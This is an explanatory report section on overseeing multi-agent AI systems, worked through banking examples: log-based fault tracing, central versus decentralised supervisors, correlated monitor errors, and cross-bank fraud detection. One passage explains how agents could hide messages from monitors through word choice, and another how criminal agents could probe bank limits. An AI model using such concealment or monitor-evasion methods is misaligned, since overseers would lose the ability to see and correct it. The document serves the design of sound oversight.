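After a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to find out where the problem began. One way is to replay the case with a single step corrected. If the replay then succeeds, that step made a difference. When several steps pass this test, an investigator might pick the earliest.

This test can fail when several agents contribute to an error, as in the courier's refusal. Suppose the courier earns $2,300 a month and three agents each wrongly deduct $150, leaving $1,850. If the bank requires $1,900, correcting any one of the deductions is enough to get the loan, and picking the earliest step leads to blaming the document agent only because it acted first. If the bank requires $2,100, no single correction is enough, so the test identifies no responsible step.

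Replaying can also require many runs, because language models give different answers to the same input. If a correction raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, an investigator needs about 95 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing all 90 messages that the five Magentic-One agents exchanged over one trivia question would take more than 8,500 runs. Every replay must simulate actions outside the software, such as a completed payment.

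Asking a language model to read the log and name the agent and step at fault takes far fewer resources. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step. A random guess would pick the right one of five agents 20% of the time, but the right one of 90 messages only about 1% of the time. High accuracy at naming agents may therefore not help anyone fix the fault.

Logs can also mislead the model that reads them, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. The investigation was more successful at tracing assignments from agent to agent, where there was a recorded chain to follow. The Cooperative AI Foundation also wants to fund tools that trace failures to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation, and displays that let people explore a population of agents while it runs.

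### Cost, privacy and messages that people cannot read

Text takes up little storage space. Even 10,000 logs as long as the one from Magentic-One would take up less than half a gigabyte. But people could not read them all, so software has to do most of the reading and people have to choose what to check.

Logs can become expensive to store when they repeat the same messages. Agents often receive the conversation so far with every new message. If Magentic-One's agents had done so and the log had copied their full input each time, it would have grown from 7,230 words to more than 320,000. Saving each message once and referring to it by number avoids this repetition.

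Many systems also reduce costs by keeping only a sample of their records, but the agents have to sample the same cases. If two agents each keep a random 1% of their records independently, the bank will have both sides of only one hand-off in 10,000. If they both choose by trace number, it will have both sides of one in 100. The bank could also keep every case that ends in a refusal, a complaint or an alarm.

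Combined logs create privacy risks that separate ones do not. A bank's customer-service log might mention a customer's illness and its credit log might contain the same customer's payslips, so joining the two would reveal more than either team needed to know. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an organisation could also use such monitoring to surveil workers or customers. A bank can limit the risk by replacing names with codes, storing message contents separately from the record of who contacted whom, deleting contents sooner, and logging who reads them. Monitoring across several banks makes these choices harder, because customers would have to trust the other banks as well as their own.

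Even with full access, a supervisor may not understand the messages. The concerns that Reid and colleagues list about systems of agents include communication that drifts until humans can no longer read it, and agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They also note that some current oversight techniques depend on properties of today's models that may not last. Monitoring written messages could fail in this way if agents start to exchange codes or raw numbers because these are more efficient than sentences.

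An agent can hide a message in very little text. If it can choose between two equally natural words at 20 points in a letter, it can encode any of more than a million messages, and each version of the letter would look innocent. Fixed forms give agents fewer choices of wording. Another model could also paraphrase every message before delivery, which would disrupt a code based on word choice but might change a figure or omit a warning.

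Paraphrasing a message can also serve as a test. If the receiving agent behaves very differently after a rewording that people consider equivalent, the original wording may have carried something they missed. The agent may also just be sensitive to wording, as many language models are, so the test would need a comparison with messages known to be harmless. Supervisors who cannot interpret a message can still record who sent it to whom and measure the prices, refusals or payments that followed.

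## How to divide supervision among several supervisors

Even with good records, a bank still has to decide who reads them and who may stop an agent. It could give both jobs to one central supervisor. It could also set up a hierarchy in which local supervisors report to a senior one, or have several supervisors, who each see only part of the system, work as peers.

### One supervisor, a hierarchy or a group of peers

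Suppose a bank's agents make payments for business customers, and ten regional teams run those agents. The three arrangements would differ as follows:

| Arrangement | What the supervisors see | Where the load builds up | What happens when a supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Everything that reaches the shared log | At the centre, which handles every alert | Either all supervision stops or all payments do |
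| Hierarchy | Local supervisors see their region, and the senior one sees their summaries | At the top, if local supervisors pass too much up | One region loses its supervisor, or nobody sees patterns across regions |
| Peers | Their own region and whatever the others send | In the messages between peers | The others carry on with a gap in their view |

If the agents make 100,000 payments a day and 0.5% of those payments raise an alert, the central supervisor has 500 alerts to examine. If one person can examine 60 a day, the work takes nine people. But when nine people share the queue, each sees only a ninth of the alerts, so the bank has again divided what its supervisors see, without planning to. Reid and colleagues include oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene among the failures they expect in systems of agents.

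A hierarchy reduces the senior supervisor's load by passing up only some of the information that regional supervisors see. Suppose each regional supervisor raises an alert when its customers make more than five payments to the same account in a day. If a fraudster's account receives three payments from each of ten regions that day, no region raises an alert. A senior supervisor who receives only alerts therefore sees nothing. If the regions also pass up a count for every receiving account, the senior supervisor can add the counts and easily spot the 30 payments. Someone has to decide beforehand which totals the regions pass up.

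Some builders of agent systems already use a hierarchy in which software agents supervise other agents. Bisconti and colleagues describe supervising agents that sit between the human operators and the working agents, flag anomalies, and can suspend the work when a metric passes a threshold.

Supervisors who work as peers need no senior supervisor, but they have to keep one another informed. With ten peers, that means communication between 45 pairs. They can share a message board instead, but then they all depend on the board.

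Using peer supervisors does not always make a system more reliable, either. A central supervisor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If every payment needs approval from three peers that are each this reliable and fail independently, payments stop for about 26 hours a year. If approval from any one of them is enough, payments almost never stop, but one faulty supervisor can approve anything. The bank also has to decide whether to treat a missing response as approval, which lets every payment past a crashed supervisor, or as refusal, which lets a crash stop payments.

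### When partial views are enough

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s in systems such as factories and communication networks. They describe a system by the sequences of events that can happen in it. Each supervisor can see some events and block some events. The supervisors aim to enforce a common rule about which sequences are acceptable.

In *Think globally, act locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) found a condition that holds exactly when suitable local supervisors exist. If a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise the acceptable sequences, a computer can test whether the condition holds and, if it does, work out what each supervisor should do.

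The rule can't depend on blocking an event that no supervisor can block. For example, if customers can withdraw cash from another company's machine, the bank's payment supervisors can't enforce a rule that requires blocking those withdrawals.

The other requirement is co-observability. As Yin describes it in *Synthesis of Decentralized Supervisors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, whenever the rule requires blocking an event, at least one supervisor that can block it must be certain, from what it has seen, that the event must be blocked. This can be a different supervisor each time.

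This version of co-observability applies when any supervisor may veto an event. A different fusion rule, the engineering term for a way of combining several supervisors' decisions, requires a different version. If any supervisor may clear an event, then whenever the event should go ahead, at least one supervisor must be certain that it may. All supervisors must then agree to block an event. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) states this requirement for two supervisors.

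### A payment with two warnings

Suppose a bank has one supervisor that sees whether a payment comes from an unfamiliar device and another that sees whether the payee is new. Customers often buy new phones and pay new suppliers, so the bank wants to block a payment only when both warnings appear.

Suppose one supervisor checks for unfamiliar devices, another checks for new payees, and only payments with both warnings should be blocked. Letting either supervisor veto a payment does not work, because neither can see the other's warning. If the device supervisor vetoes every payment from an unfamiliar device, it also blocks customers who are paying an old supplier from a new phone. The payee supervisor has the same problem, and if neither vetoes, payments with both warnings go through. If 200 of 10,000 payments come from unfamiliar devices, 300 go to new payees, and 10 do both, vetoing on every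 warning blocks 490 payments, 480 of them wrongly.

The rule "either may clear" blocks exactly the right payments. Each supervisor clears a payment when it sees no warning, and the bank blocks the payments that neither supervisor has cleared, which are the 10 with both warnings.

If the bank instead wanted to block every payment with at least one warning, "either may veto" would do exactly that, and "either may clear" would fail. So neither rule is stronger than the other. *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) credits this result to Yoo and Lafortune, who proved it in 2002. Yoo and Lafortune also showed that designers can choose the rule separately for each kind of event. A bank might let either supervisor veto a change to a customer's login details, where a delay does little harm, but let either one clear an ordinary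 payment.

Both of these methods fail for some rules that the supervisors could still enforce by giving more detailed answers. Suppose the bank always allows payments to trusted payees, never to blacklisted ones, and to new payees only from familiar devices. If a payment to a new payee comes from an unfamiliar device, the bank must block it, but neither supervisor can be certain of that, so the veto rule fails. If it comes from a familiar device, it may go ahead, but again neither supervisor can be certain, so the clearing rule fails too.

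Conditional decisions solve this. The device supervisor answers "clear it unless the other supervisor blocks it" for a familiar device and "block it unless the other supervisor clears it" for an unfamiliar one. The payee supervisor clears trusted payees, blocks blacklisted ones, and answers "don't know" for new ones. All six combinations of device and payee get the right result. Neither supervisor learns what the other has seen, and a simple program can combine their answers.

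Ritsuka and Rudie (2021), in *Do What You Know*, connect each such decision to what the supervisor can be certain of. In a later comparison, they add that under the veto rule, "allow" can mean either that a supervisor is certain an event is acceptable or that it does not know. A bank's log should record which meaning applies. Otherwise, two approvals from supervisors that could not judge the payment will look like two successful checks.

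### A payment where two names must match

A customer types the name of the person she wants to pay, along with an account number. Her bank sees the name she typed, and the payee's bank sees the name on the account. The banks want to block the payment if the two names differ.

Suppose the only possible names are Ali and Bea, and a customer who means to pay Ali enters Bea's account number. Under the veto rule, either the customer's bank or Bea's bank has to block this payment. If the customer's bank vetoes payments intended for Ali, it also stops the correct ones, and if Bea's bank vetoes payments into Bea's account, it also stops payments from people who mean to pay Bea.

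The clearing rule fails too. For a correct payment to Ali to go through, one of the banks must clear it after seeing only "Ali". That bank would also clear a payment where the other bank sees "Bea". Conditional decisions don't help, because they rely on one supervisor being certain when the other is not, and here neither bank is ever certain.

The banks therefore have to exchange a message. In practice, the customer's bank sends the name she typed to the payee's bank, which compares it with the name on the account and replies that it matches, nearly matches or does not match. Once the payee's bank receives the typed name, it has both facts and can decide alone. Komenda and Masopust make the general point in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that supervisors cannot solve some problems of this kind unless they communicate.

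The message can be short, but it must contain enough information to tell names apart. If there were only two possible names, each bank could send one binary digit to a program that compares them. With millions of names, one digit would make about half of all wrong pairs look like matches, while 20 digits would reduce this to about one in a million without revealing the names directly. But such a code would also make "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" look like different people, so the bank that makes the comparison usually needs the name itself.

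Sometimes supervisors have to send numbers instead of verdicts. Tripakis's *Decentralized Observation Problems* gives an abstract example that resembles reconciling invoices with payments. One supervisor counts invoices, another counts payments, and the books are right only if the counts are equal. If each reported only whether its count was odd or even, a comparison would catch one extra payment but miss two. No fixed set of short answers is enough if the counts can grow without limit.

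### What no general method can decide

With two warnings or two names, it is easy to list every combination, but real processes involve long sequences of events. For several versions of the problem, no program can correctly determine for every process whether local supervisors could enforce the rule, however long it runs. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

Lamouchi and Thistle (2000), in *Effective control synthesis for DES under partial observations*, gave a working procedure for one supervisor with a partial view and showed that a natural extension of the problem to decentralised control is undecidable. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that detecting whether a rule has been broken is decidable with one observer but undecidable with two or more.

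This second result holds even if the observers keep everything they see and later send it all to one place, because the combined records may not show the order of events. Suppose someone changes the phone number on an account, and a payment leaves the same account. If the change came first, the bank wants to investigate, because a thief may have redirected the security codes. But if one supervisor records the change, the other records the payment, and neither records the time, the combined records are the same whichever event came first.

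Timestamps from a common clock would show the order of events. Tripakis leaves them out because simple monitors often lack synchronised clocks and because adding them would change the problem considerably. A bank that pools logs from several systems should therefore check that their clocks are synchronised before it relies on the combined record.

The fusion rule also affects whether the problem is decidable. Under the veto and clearing rules, a computer can test whether suitable supervisors exist. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) reviews results showing that the computation needed grows moderately with the size of the system, but that the problem can become very hard as the number of supervisors grows. The paper then proves that the problem is undecidable under a rule whose result depends only on whether two yes-or-no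 answers agree.

A supervisor that switches from "allow" to "block" can only make the joint decision stricter under the veto rule. If the rule compares answers instead, the same switch can block a payment or release it, depending on the other supervisor's answer. The usual methods for finding good local rules don't work in that case, because they rely on the same switch always moving the joint decision in the same direction.

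A hierarchy doesn't avoid these difficulties. *Supervisory Control Architecture for Discrete-Event Systems* (Feng and Wonham, 2008) adds coordinators above local supervisors to reduce the computation, and gives conditions under which this blocks nothing unnecessarily. But *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Miao, Komenda and colleagues) shows that no algorithm can check some other conditions that engineers use for hierarchies with partial views. Even with a single central supervisor, if it cannot see every event, finding out whether it can enforce a rule is computationally intractable in general, according to work that Rudie and Willems (1993) extended to several supervisors in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*.

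As with responsibility gaps, a bank can still check a small process by going through every case. A computer can sort the possible sequences of events by what each supervisor would see and search for two that look the same to every supervisor but need different decisions. If it finds such a pair, the bank has to let at least one supervisor see more.

The check should also cover whether legitimate payments can finish. A bank could satisfy a rule against bad payments by blocking every payment, and two cautious supervisors could wait for each other forever. According to Yin's earlier work on supervisor design, finding local supervisors that are both safe and free of such blockages is also undecidable.

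A more basic limit for agents that communicate in free text is that the theory assumes a complete list of events and supervisors that never misread them. A payment system can come close to meeting these assumptions, since a payment either leaves the account or does not. But a supervisor judging whether an agent's message is misleading will sometimes be wrong, and the result then depends on whether the other supervisors misjudge the same message.

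### When supervisors miss the same cases

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful payments, and the bank blocks a payment if any of them flags it. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful payments get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If the monitors are identical, 10% still get through, because the second and third miss the same payments as the first.

Most real monitors have misses that partly overlap. Suppose a bank's three monitors each miss 10% of harmful payments, and half of those misses have a common cause, such as a type of fraud that none of them has seen before. All three then miss the same 5% of harmful payments. Their other misses are independent and almost never coincide, so together the monitors miss just over 5%. Adding seven more monitors with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%. If the bank instead reduced the misses from the common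 cause to 1% of harmful payments, the three monitors together would miss only about 1.1%, even if each still missed 10% on its own.

Independence also affects false alarms. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 5% of good payments. With three independent monitors, the results depend on how many flags the bank requires:

| The bank blocks a payment if | Harmful payments missed | Good payments blocked |
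|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags it | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Three identical monitors would miss 10% and wrongly block 5% under any of these rules. If the monitors are independent, requiring two flags leads to fewer misses and fewer wrongly blocked payments than using a single monitor. Requiring only one flag catches nearly everything but blocks one good payment in seven, which few banks would accept unless a person could quickly release the blocked payments.

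Studies suggest that different language models' mistakes are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the source of the job-market simulation described earlier, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

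The 60% figure measures how often wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong about the same question, so a bank cannot use it in the calculation above. But it does suggest that agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than a supervisor might assume.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models judging other models gave higher scores to those that resembled them. They measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlapped, beyond what chance and the models' accuracy would produce. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. An organisation that upgrades all its agents and monitors to the best available models could therefore make each one more accurate but their remaining mistakes more similar.

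The same concern arises in investigations, since the agents that analysed the Hugging Face attack ran on one of the models involved in it. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) warn that financial firms depend heavily on a few outside models, which makes both the firms and their regulators vulnerable to an attack on those models. Their layered proposal, which includes agents run by regulators, calls for components that differ in design and autonomy, from fixed rules to agents. They do not test whether this variety makes failures less correlated.

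The evidence on accurate models suggests that buying a second model from another company may not vary the monitors enough. Combining a fixed spending limit, a statistical model of past payments and a language model that reads the messages is likely to give monitors that fail for more varied reasons. They also need separate inputs, unlike the four assessments in MASCA, which all started from the same prepared data.

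Supervisors can also become correlated by seeing one another's verdicts. If the second monitor sees that the first has cleared a payment, it may clear the payment too, and a third may then treat their agreement as strong evidence. Having each supervisor record its verdict before seeing the others' would prevent this, and they could still discuss disagreements afterwards.

A bank with three monitors can measure how often they all miss the same payments by sending 1,000 known harmful payments through each monitor and counting how many get past all three. If each monitor misses 100 and the misses are independent, about one payment should get past all three. A result of 50 would point to a common cause, and the bank could read those 50 cases to look for it. The test can't reveal a weakness to kinds of fraud that the bank did not think to include.

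### How errors spread in different teams

Researchers have measured how errors spread in teams of language models, mostly in teams that carry out tasks rather than supervise. The results are still relevant to supervision because some of these teams include an agent that checks the others' work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent working alone with several kinds of team, in 180 combinations of model, task and structure. They estimated how much each kind of team multiplied errors compared with the single agent:

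| Team structure | Errors compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Agents work separately and nobody checks them | 17.2 times |
| Peers exchange and discuss their results | 7.8 times |
| A central agent assigns and checks the work | 4.4 times |

Central coordination contained errors better than discussion among peers, and both were much better than no checking. But all three kinds of team multiplied errors, so by this measure a team with a coordinator was no safer than a single agent. The exact factors depend on how the study counted errors, and they are less likely to carry over to other settings than the ranking of the three kinds of team.

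The best-performing structure varied with the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at once, centrally coordinated teams did about 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, teams of peers did 9.2% better than a single agent, and centrally coordinated teams did 0.2% better. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

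Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced faulty agents into multi-agent teams. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in two designs with no agent in charge. A sound leader and a second worker can each catch a mistake, but a faulty leader's instructions reach every agent below it.

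Bisconti and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of links. Dense links between agents speed up coordination but also spread errors quickly, while sparse links slow both errors and corrections. They suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents. A supervisor can usefully compare that time with how long it takes to notice the error and act. If a wrong account number reaches half the payment agents in two minutes and a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the supervisor needs an automatic hold, however the team is structured.

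### When a centre is better, and when it is not

In principle, a central supervisor that sees everything could enforce any rule that local supervisors can, because it could work out what each of them would decide and combine the answers. Local supervisors cannot always enforce the rules that a central one can, as the two names show. According to Tripakis, pooled observation can work only if a single observer who saw all the events in order could tell good behaviour from bad. A central supervisor also has one clock and one record, and doesn't need to wait for peers to agree. These are strong reasons for a bank that owns all its agents and has a moderate number of cases to use a central supervisor, and the experiments on team structure give some support for this.

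Distributed supervision makes more sense when those conditions fail. A central supervisor is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it controls all the oversight. Kurshan and colleagues propose independent monitoring hierarchies mainly for this reason, so that an attacker cannot gain that control by taking over a few control points. Local supervisors can also act without waiting for a reply from the centre, and may recognise that an odd-looking payment is normal for a particular customer. They can keep working when the centre fails, provided the bank has given them the authority to block payments on their own.

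A bank can combine the two. Regional supervisors could veto payments they can recognise as harmful from local facts, and send the centre a count for every receiving account so that the centre can detect a pattern like the 30 small payments. The centre could be allowed to hold payments but not to release one that a region has vetoed. An attacker who took over the centre could then stop the bank's payments, but people would notice that at once.

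## Fraud detection: supervision across banks

The agents in the earlier payment examples moved money while supervisors watched them. Fraud-detection agents are often supervisors themselves, because their job is to watch customers' payments and stop fraudulent ones. They can fail together like any other agents, and each bank's agents see only that bank's part of a scheme.

### Agents inside one bank

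A bank might divide fraud detection among four agents. A scoring agent gives every payment a risk score and blocks the riskiest. A rule agent studies recent frauds and proposes new rules, such as holding any payment above $2,000 from a phone the customer registered that day. An investigating agent gathers the records related to a suspicious payment, and a reporting agent drafts the report the bank must send to the authorities if the suspicion holds up.

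*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for a similar division of work, in which separate agents prepare data, find anomalies and write reports. One system, Co-Investigator AI, splits anti-money-laundering work into planning, detection and validation. Its agents share a memory, another agent judges their work, and people oversee the process.

The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose earlier AI systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to activity in its digital channels. The bank now uses an agent to look for emerging fraud patterns, assess how serious they are and draft rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

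The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period in 2025. This is a reported before-and-after comparison, so losses could also have fallen because criminals moved to other banks or customers paid attention to the bank's warnings. The case also includes no figure for legitimate payments that the new rules stopped. A better test would apply each new rule to a random half of payments and, for the rest, only record what the rule would have done.

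Approving each rule separately is also a local check. If 100 rules each wrongly stop 0.1% of honest payments, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 9.5%. An analyst could reasonably accept each rule and never see the total. The bank therefore has to measure what all its rules stop together whenever it adds a new rule.

### How a block changes what the next agent learns

When a bank blocks a payment, it often cannot find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 large payments to new foreign payees each month, and 50 of them are frauds. If the bank records all 1,000 as fraud, the next scoring model learns that such payments are always fraudulent. If the bank leaves them out, the training data contain almost no fraud of this kind, and the model may score such payments as safe. The rule agent might then propose dropping a rule that was working.

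The Financial Stability Board warns that biased outcomes can reinforce themselves in this way, because they generate the data that shapes later decisions. A bank can reduce the problem by recording "blocked" and "confirmed fraud" as different outcomes. It can also let through a random 1% of the payments that the rule would have blocked, much as a lender might approve a few random applicants below its pass mark. In this example, the bank would let through ten payments a month, including about one fraud every two months. After a year, it would know the outcomes of 120 payments, enough to estimate roughly how often the rule is right.

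A false fraud flag can also affect a lending decision. The self-employed courier receives small payments from dozens of strangers and soon spends much of the money on fuel and repairs. An account that criminals use to pass on stolen money can look much the same. If the scoring agent writes "possible fraud" in the courier's record, the credit agent may refuse a loan because of it. A hold on incoming payments can lead to the same refusal without any note, because the income agent lowers its estimate when fewer deposits arrive.

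An investigator might clear the courier a week later, but that would not reopen the loan decision. The bank needs to know which agents read the flag so it can rerun their decisions. Each flag should also include its reason, status and expiry date, so other agents do not treat an early suspicion as a finding.

### Six accounts at three banks

Criminals use mule accounts to pass along stolen money. The account holder may be an accomplice or may have been tricked into forwarding a payment. Suppose two accounts at each of three banks receive $8,000 from different fraud victims, and within an hour all six forward the money to one account at a fourth bank.

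| Who is looking | What they see |
|---|---|
| Each of the first three banks | Two customers receive $8,000 and soon pay it to an account elsewhere |
| The fourth bank | One customer receives six payments of $8,000 from people at three banks |
| Anyone with all the records | $48,000 from six victims passes through six accounts and ends up in one |

Each of the first three banks could flag accounts where money leaves soon after it arrives, but honest customers also move money quickly, for example when they sell a car and buy another the same day. If 2,000 honest customers do something similar each week, the two mules would be hard to find among the flagged accounts. The fourth bank has a better clue, but a travel agent collecting payments for a group trip would look much the same. The bank cannot see that each sender had only just received the money.

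The banks can combine their records into a payment graph, in which accounts are points and payments are arrows between them. A program can then search for several accounts that each receive a sum and quickly send it to the same account. Few honest customers do this, although relatives might each receive an inheritance and put it towards the same house. A match is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud.

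A single bank can find some links between its own customers' accounts. The Financial Stability Board describes a digital bank that compares both the faces and the backgrounds in customers' identity photographs. Similar backgrounds can indicate that one person controls several accounts. But the bank can't compare its photographs with those held by other banks.

### When software agents run the scheme

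A criminal could give much of this work to a group of language-model agents. One could write to victims, another could operate the mule accounts, and a third could decide where to send the money. Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, warned in July 2026 that AI can make phishing more personal and persuasive "at scale", according to CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions*.

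No single detector would cover the whole scheme. The messaging company could see the conversations with victims, and the banks could see the payments. The company that supplies the language model might see the agents' instructions, but a request to write a friendly message or pick an amount below $8,500 looks harmless by itself. If the criminals ran a model on their own computers, no outside supervisor would see the instructions.

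Agents could easily vary the amounts and the delays before forwarding them, which would defeat a rule that checks for equal sums. They could also send the money through more accounts. But if the criminals want to collect it in one place, the paths still have to meet, and a large enough payment graph would show where.

Agents could also find a bank's limits by trying payments of different sizes and telling one another which ones succeeded. Each account might have only one refused payment, but a supervisor looking across the whole bank could see scattered refusals on apparently unrelated accounts, followed by a cluster of payments just below a limit.

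The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can spread a working method in this way. The investigators of that attack could read the agents' written reasoning, but a bank could not read the reasoning of a criminal's agents and would have to rely on what the agents did.

In a case study by Kurshan and colleagues, trading agents develop spoofing, the practice of placing orders they intend to cancel. A supervisor who sees only completed trades would miss this, because the misleading orders never become trades. Kurshan and colleagues propose a layered system in which regulators' agents would read anonymised signals from many firms to look for crimes involving several parties.

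### How banks can pool what they see

The most direct method is a central utility, an organisation that receives payment records from every participating bank:

1. Each bank replaces names and account numbers with codes and sends its records to the utility.
2. The utility joins the records into one payment graph and searches it for suspicious patterns.
3. The utility alerts the banks whose customers appear in a pattern, and those banks look up the real accounts and investigate.

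Every bank must turn the same account number into the same code, or the links between their records are lost. A publicly known scrambling formula isn't safe enough, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and anyone at the utility could scramble them all and look up the matches. The banks can prevent this by adding a secret key that the utility does not have. Even then, someone might recognise a customer from payment dates and amounts.

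Banks can also keep their records private and query each other about a suspect. In the mule example, the fourth bank could ask the other three whether the six senders had just received the money they forwarded. Six positive answers would reveal the pattern, and the banks would share very little data. But a bank has to be suspicious enough to ask. The query also reveals to the other banks that a customer is under suspicion, and that suspicion may be wrong.

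In federated learning, banks train a model together without sending their records anywhere:

1. A server sends every bank the same model.
2. Each bank trains it on its own records, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each clue counts.
3. Each bank sends back only the changes to the weights.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out for another round.

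For example, training at three equally large banks might raise the weight for "money leaves within an hour" by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The server would then raise that weight in the shared model by the average, 0.20. This helps all three banks detect kinds of fraud that only one of them has experienced.

The shared model might therefore give all six mule accounts higher scores. But each bank still runs it only on its own records, and no bank has the records of all six. Federated learning lets banks share what fraud looks like, but it does not link payments recorded at different banks.

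### Hiding each bank's contribution

The changes that a bank sends to the server can reveal something about its customers. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total without seeing any single bank's contribution. Every pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its figure and the other subtracts. With the changes above in hundredths, the calculation might look like this:

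| Bank | True change | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +57, +12 | 99 |
| B | 10 | −57, +41 | −6 |
| C | 20 | −12, −41 | −33 |
| Total | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The server gets the right total but cannot work out each bank's true figure from the numbers it receives. If one bank drops out partway through, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover. Banks A and B could work out C's figure by sharing their own and subtracting them from the total.

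The total can reveal private information too. If someone knows the number of suspicious accounts before and after one customer joins, the difference shows whether that customer is under suspicion. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the total. In the standard definition, including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

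In local differential privacy, banks add the noise before any data leaves them. Suppose a bank reports whether each account is suspicious, but first tosses a coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A suspicious account then gets a "yes" 75% of the time and an ordinary one 25%. In this local version, the factor compares the probabilities of the same report under any two possible true answers, so it is three (75% divided by 25%), and ε is about 1.1.

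If 1% of a million accounts are suspicious, about 255,000 get a "yes". The utility knows how the coins work, so it can estimate the true share with a typical error of less than 0.1 percentage points. But only about 3% of the accounts with a "yes" are actually suspicious. An investigator needs to know which accounts are suspicious, and the noise hides this. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to sharing totals and models than lists of suspects.

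### Project Aurora's four arrangements

In *Project Aurora*, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks, compared several ways for banks to work together against money laundering. Its data were artificial and covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted laundering schemes in the data, so they knew which accounts a detector should find.

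They tested four arrangements with privacy protection. This table gives the share of launderers that the best model found, and the reduction in false alarms compared with fixed rules at banks working alone:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each country pools its banks' records | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| All countries pool their records | About 75% | 80% |
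| Each country pools its records, and countries use federated learning | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Banks use only federated learning | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

Federated learning alone found nearly as many launderers as the hybrid. But it could miss the links between launderers at different banks, so investigators might find several members of a network without realising that they belonged together. The international pool was the best at finding whole networks across borders.

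The project's headline claim is that by cooperating, banks can find up to three times as many launderers as they do with the current approach. This figure compares the international pool with fixed rules at separate banks, which found at most 25% of launderers. Banks working alone found more than twice as many with machine-learning models as with the rules. About half of the improvement therefore came from using better models, which banks could do without sharing anything.

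The researchers first tried to protect all the data with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted. The encrypted data was too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added noise to the rest.

Real payments would be harder to analyse. The artificial records had no missing fields, every bank used the same format, and the laundering patterns never changed. Real launderers change their methods when banks start to catch them.

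### What Project Hertha adds

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives a better estimate of what cooperation alone adds, because it compared machine-learning models with other machine-learning models. It studied a payment system, the shared infrastructure banks use to send money to one another. The operator of such a system already sees payments between all its members but knows little about the people making them.

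This project also used artificial data, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. Generative models trained on anonymised bank data produced realistic spending patterns, but the 2,000 laundering schemes came from expert descriptions. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transaction, and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. Each bank had much more information, but only about its own customers.

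| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With cooperation, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they found alone, and 26% more in new types of scheme. Cooperation helped most with schemes that spread across many accounts in the same payment system, including those in which many accounts pay into one, as the six mules did. It helped much less when launderers used few accounts or mixed payment methods.

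The best results came when each bank used the payment system's risk score as one input to its own model and learned from past cases when to rely on it. Replacing the bank's own score with the payment system's score made detection worse. Using both sources resembles the advice to give supervisors different inputs, since the bank has information about the customer and the payment system has information about the network.

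Many flags were still wrong. About 1% of accounts were illicit, and each method flagged the riskiest 1%, so a method that missed about half the illicit accounts was also wrong in about half its flags. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were wrong.

Models also needed confirmed past cases to learn from. The payment system's model, which was trained on such cases, found 39% of illicit accounts, while a model that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. The banks would therefore have to keep telling the payment system how their investigations ended. But banks mostly investigate accounts that someone has flagged, so the next model may miss the same frauds as the current one.

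### From trials to real customers

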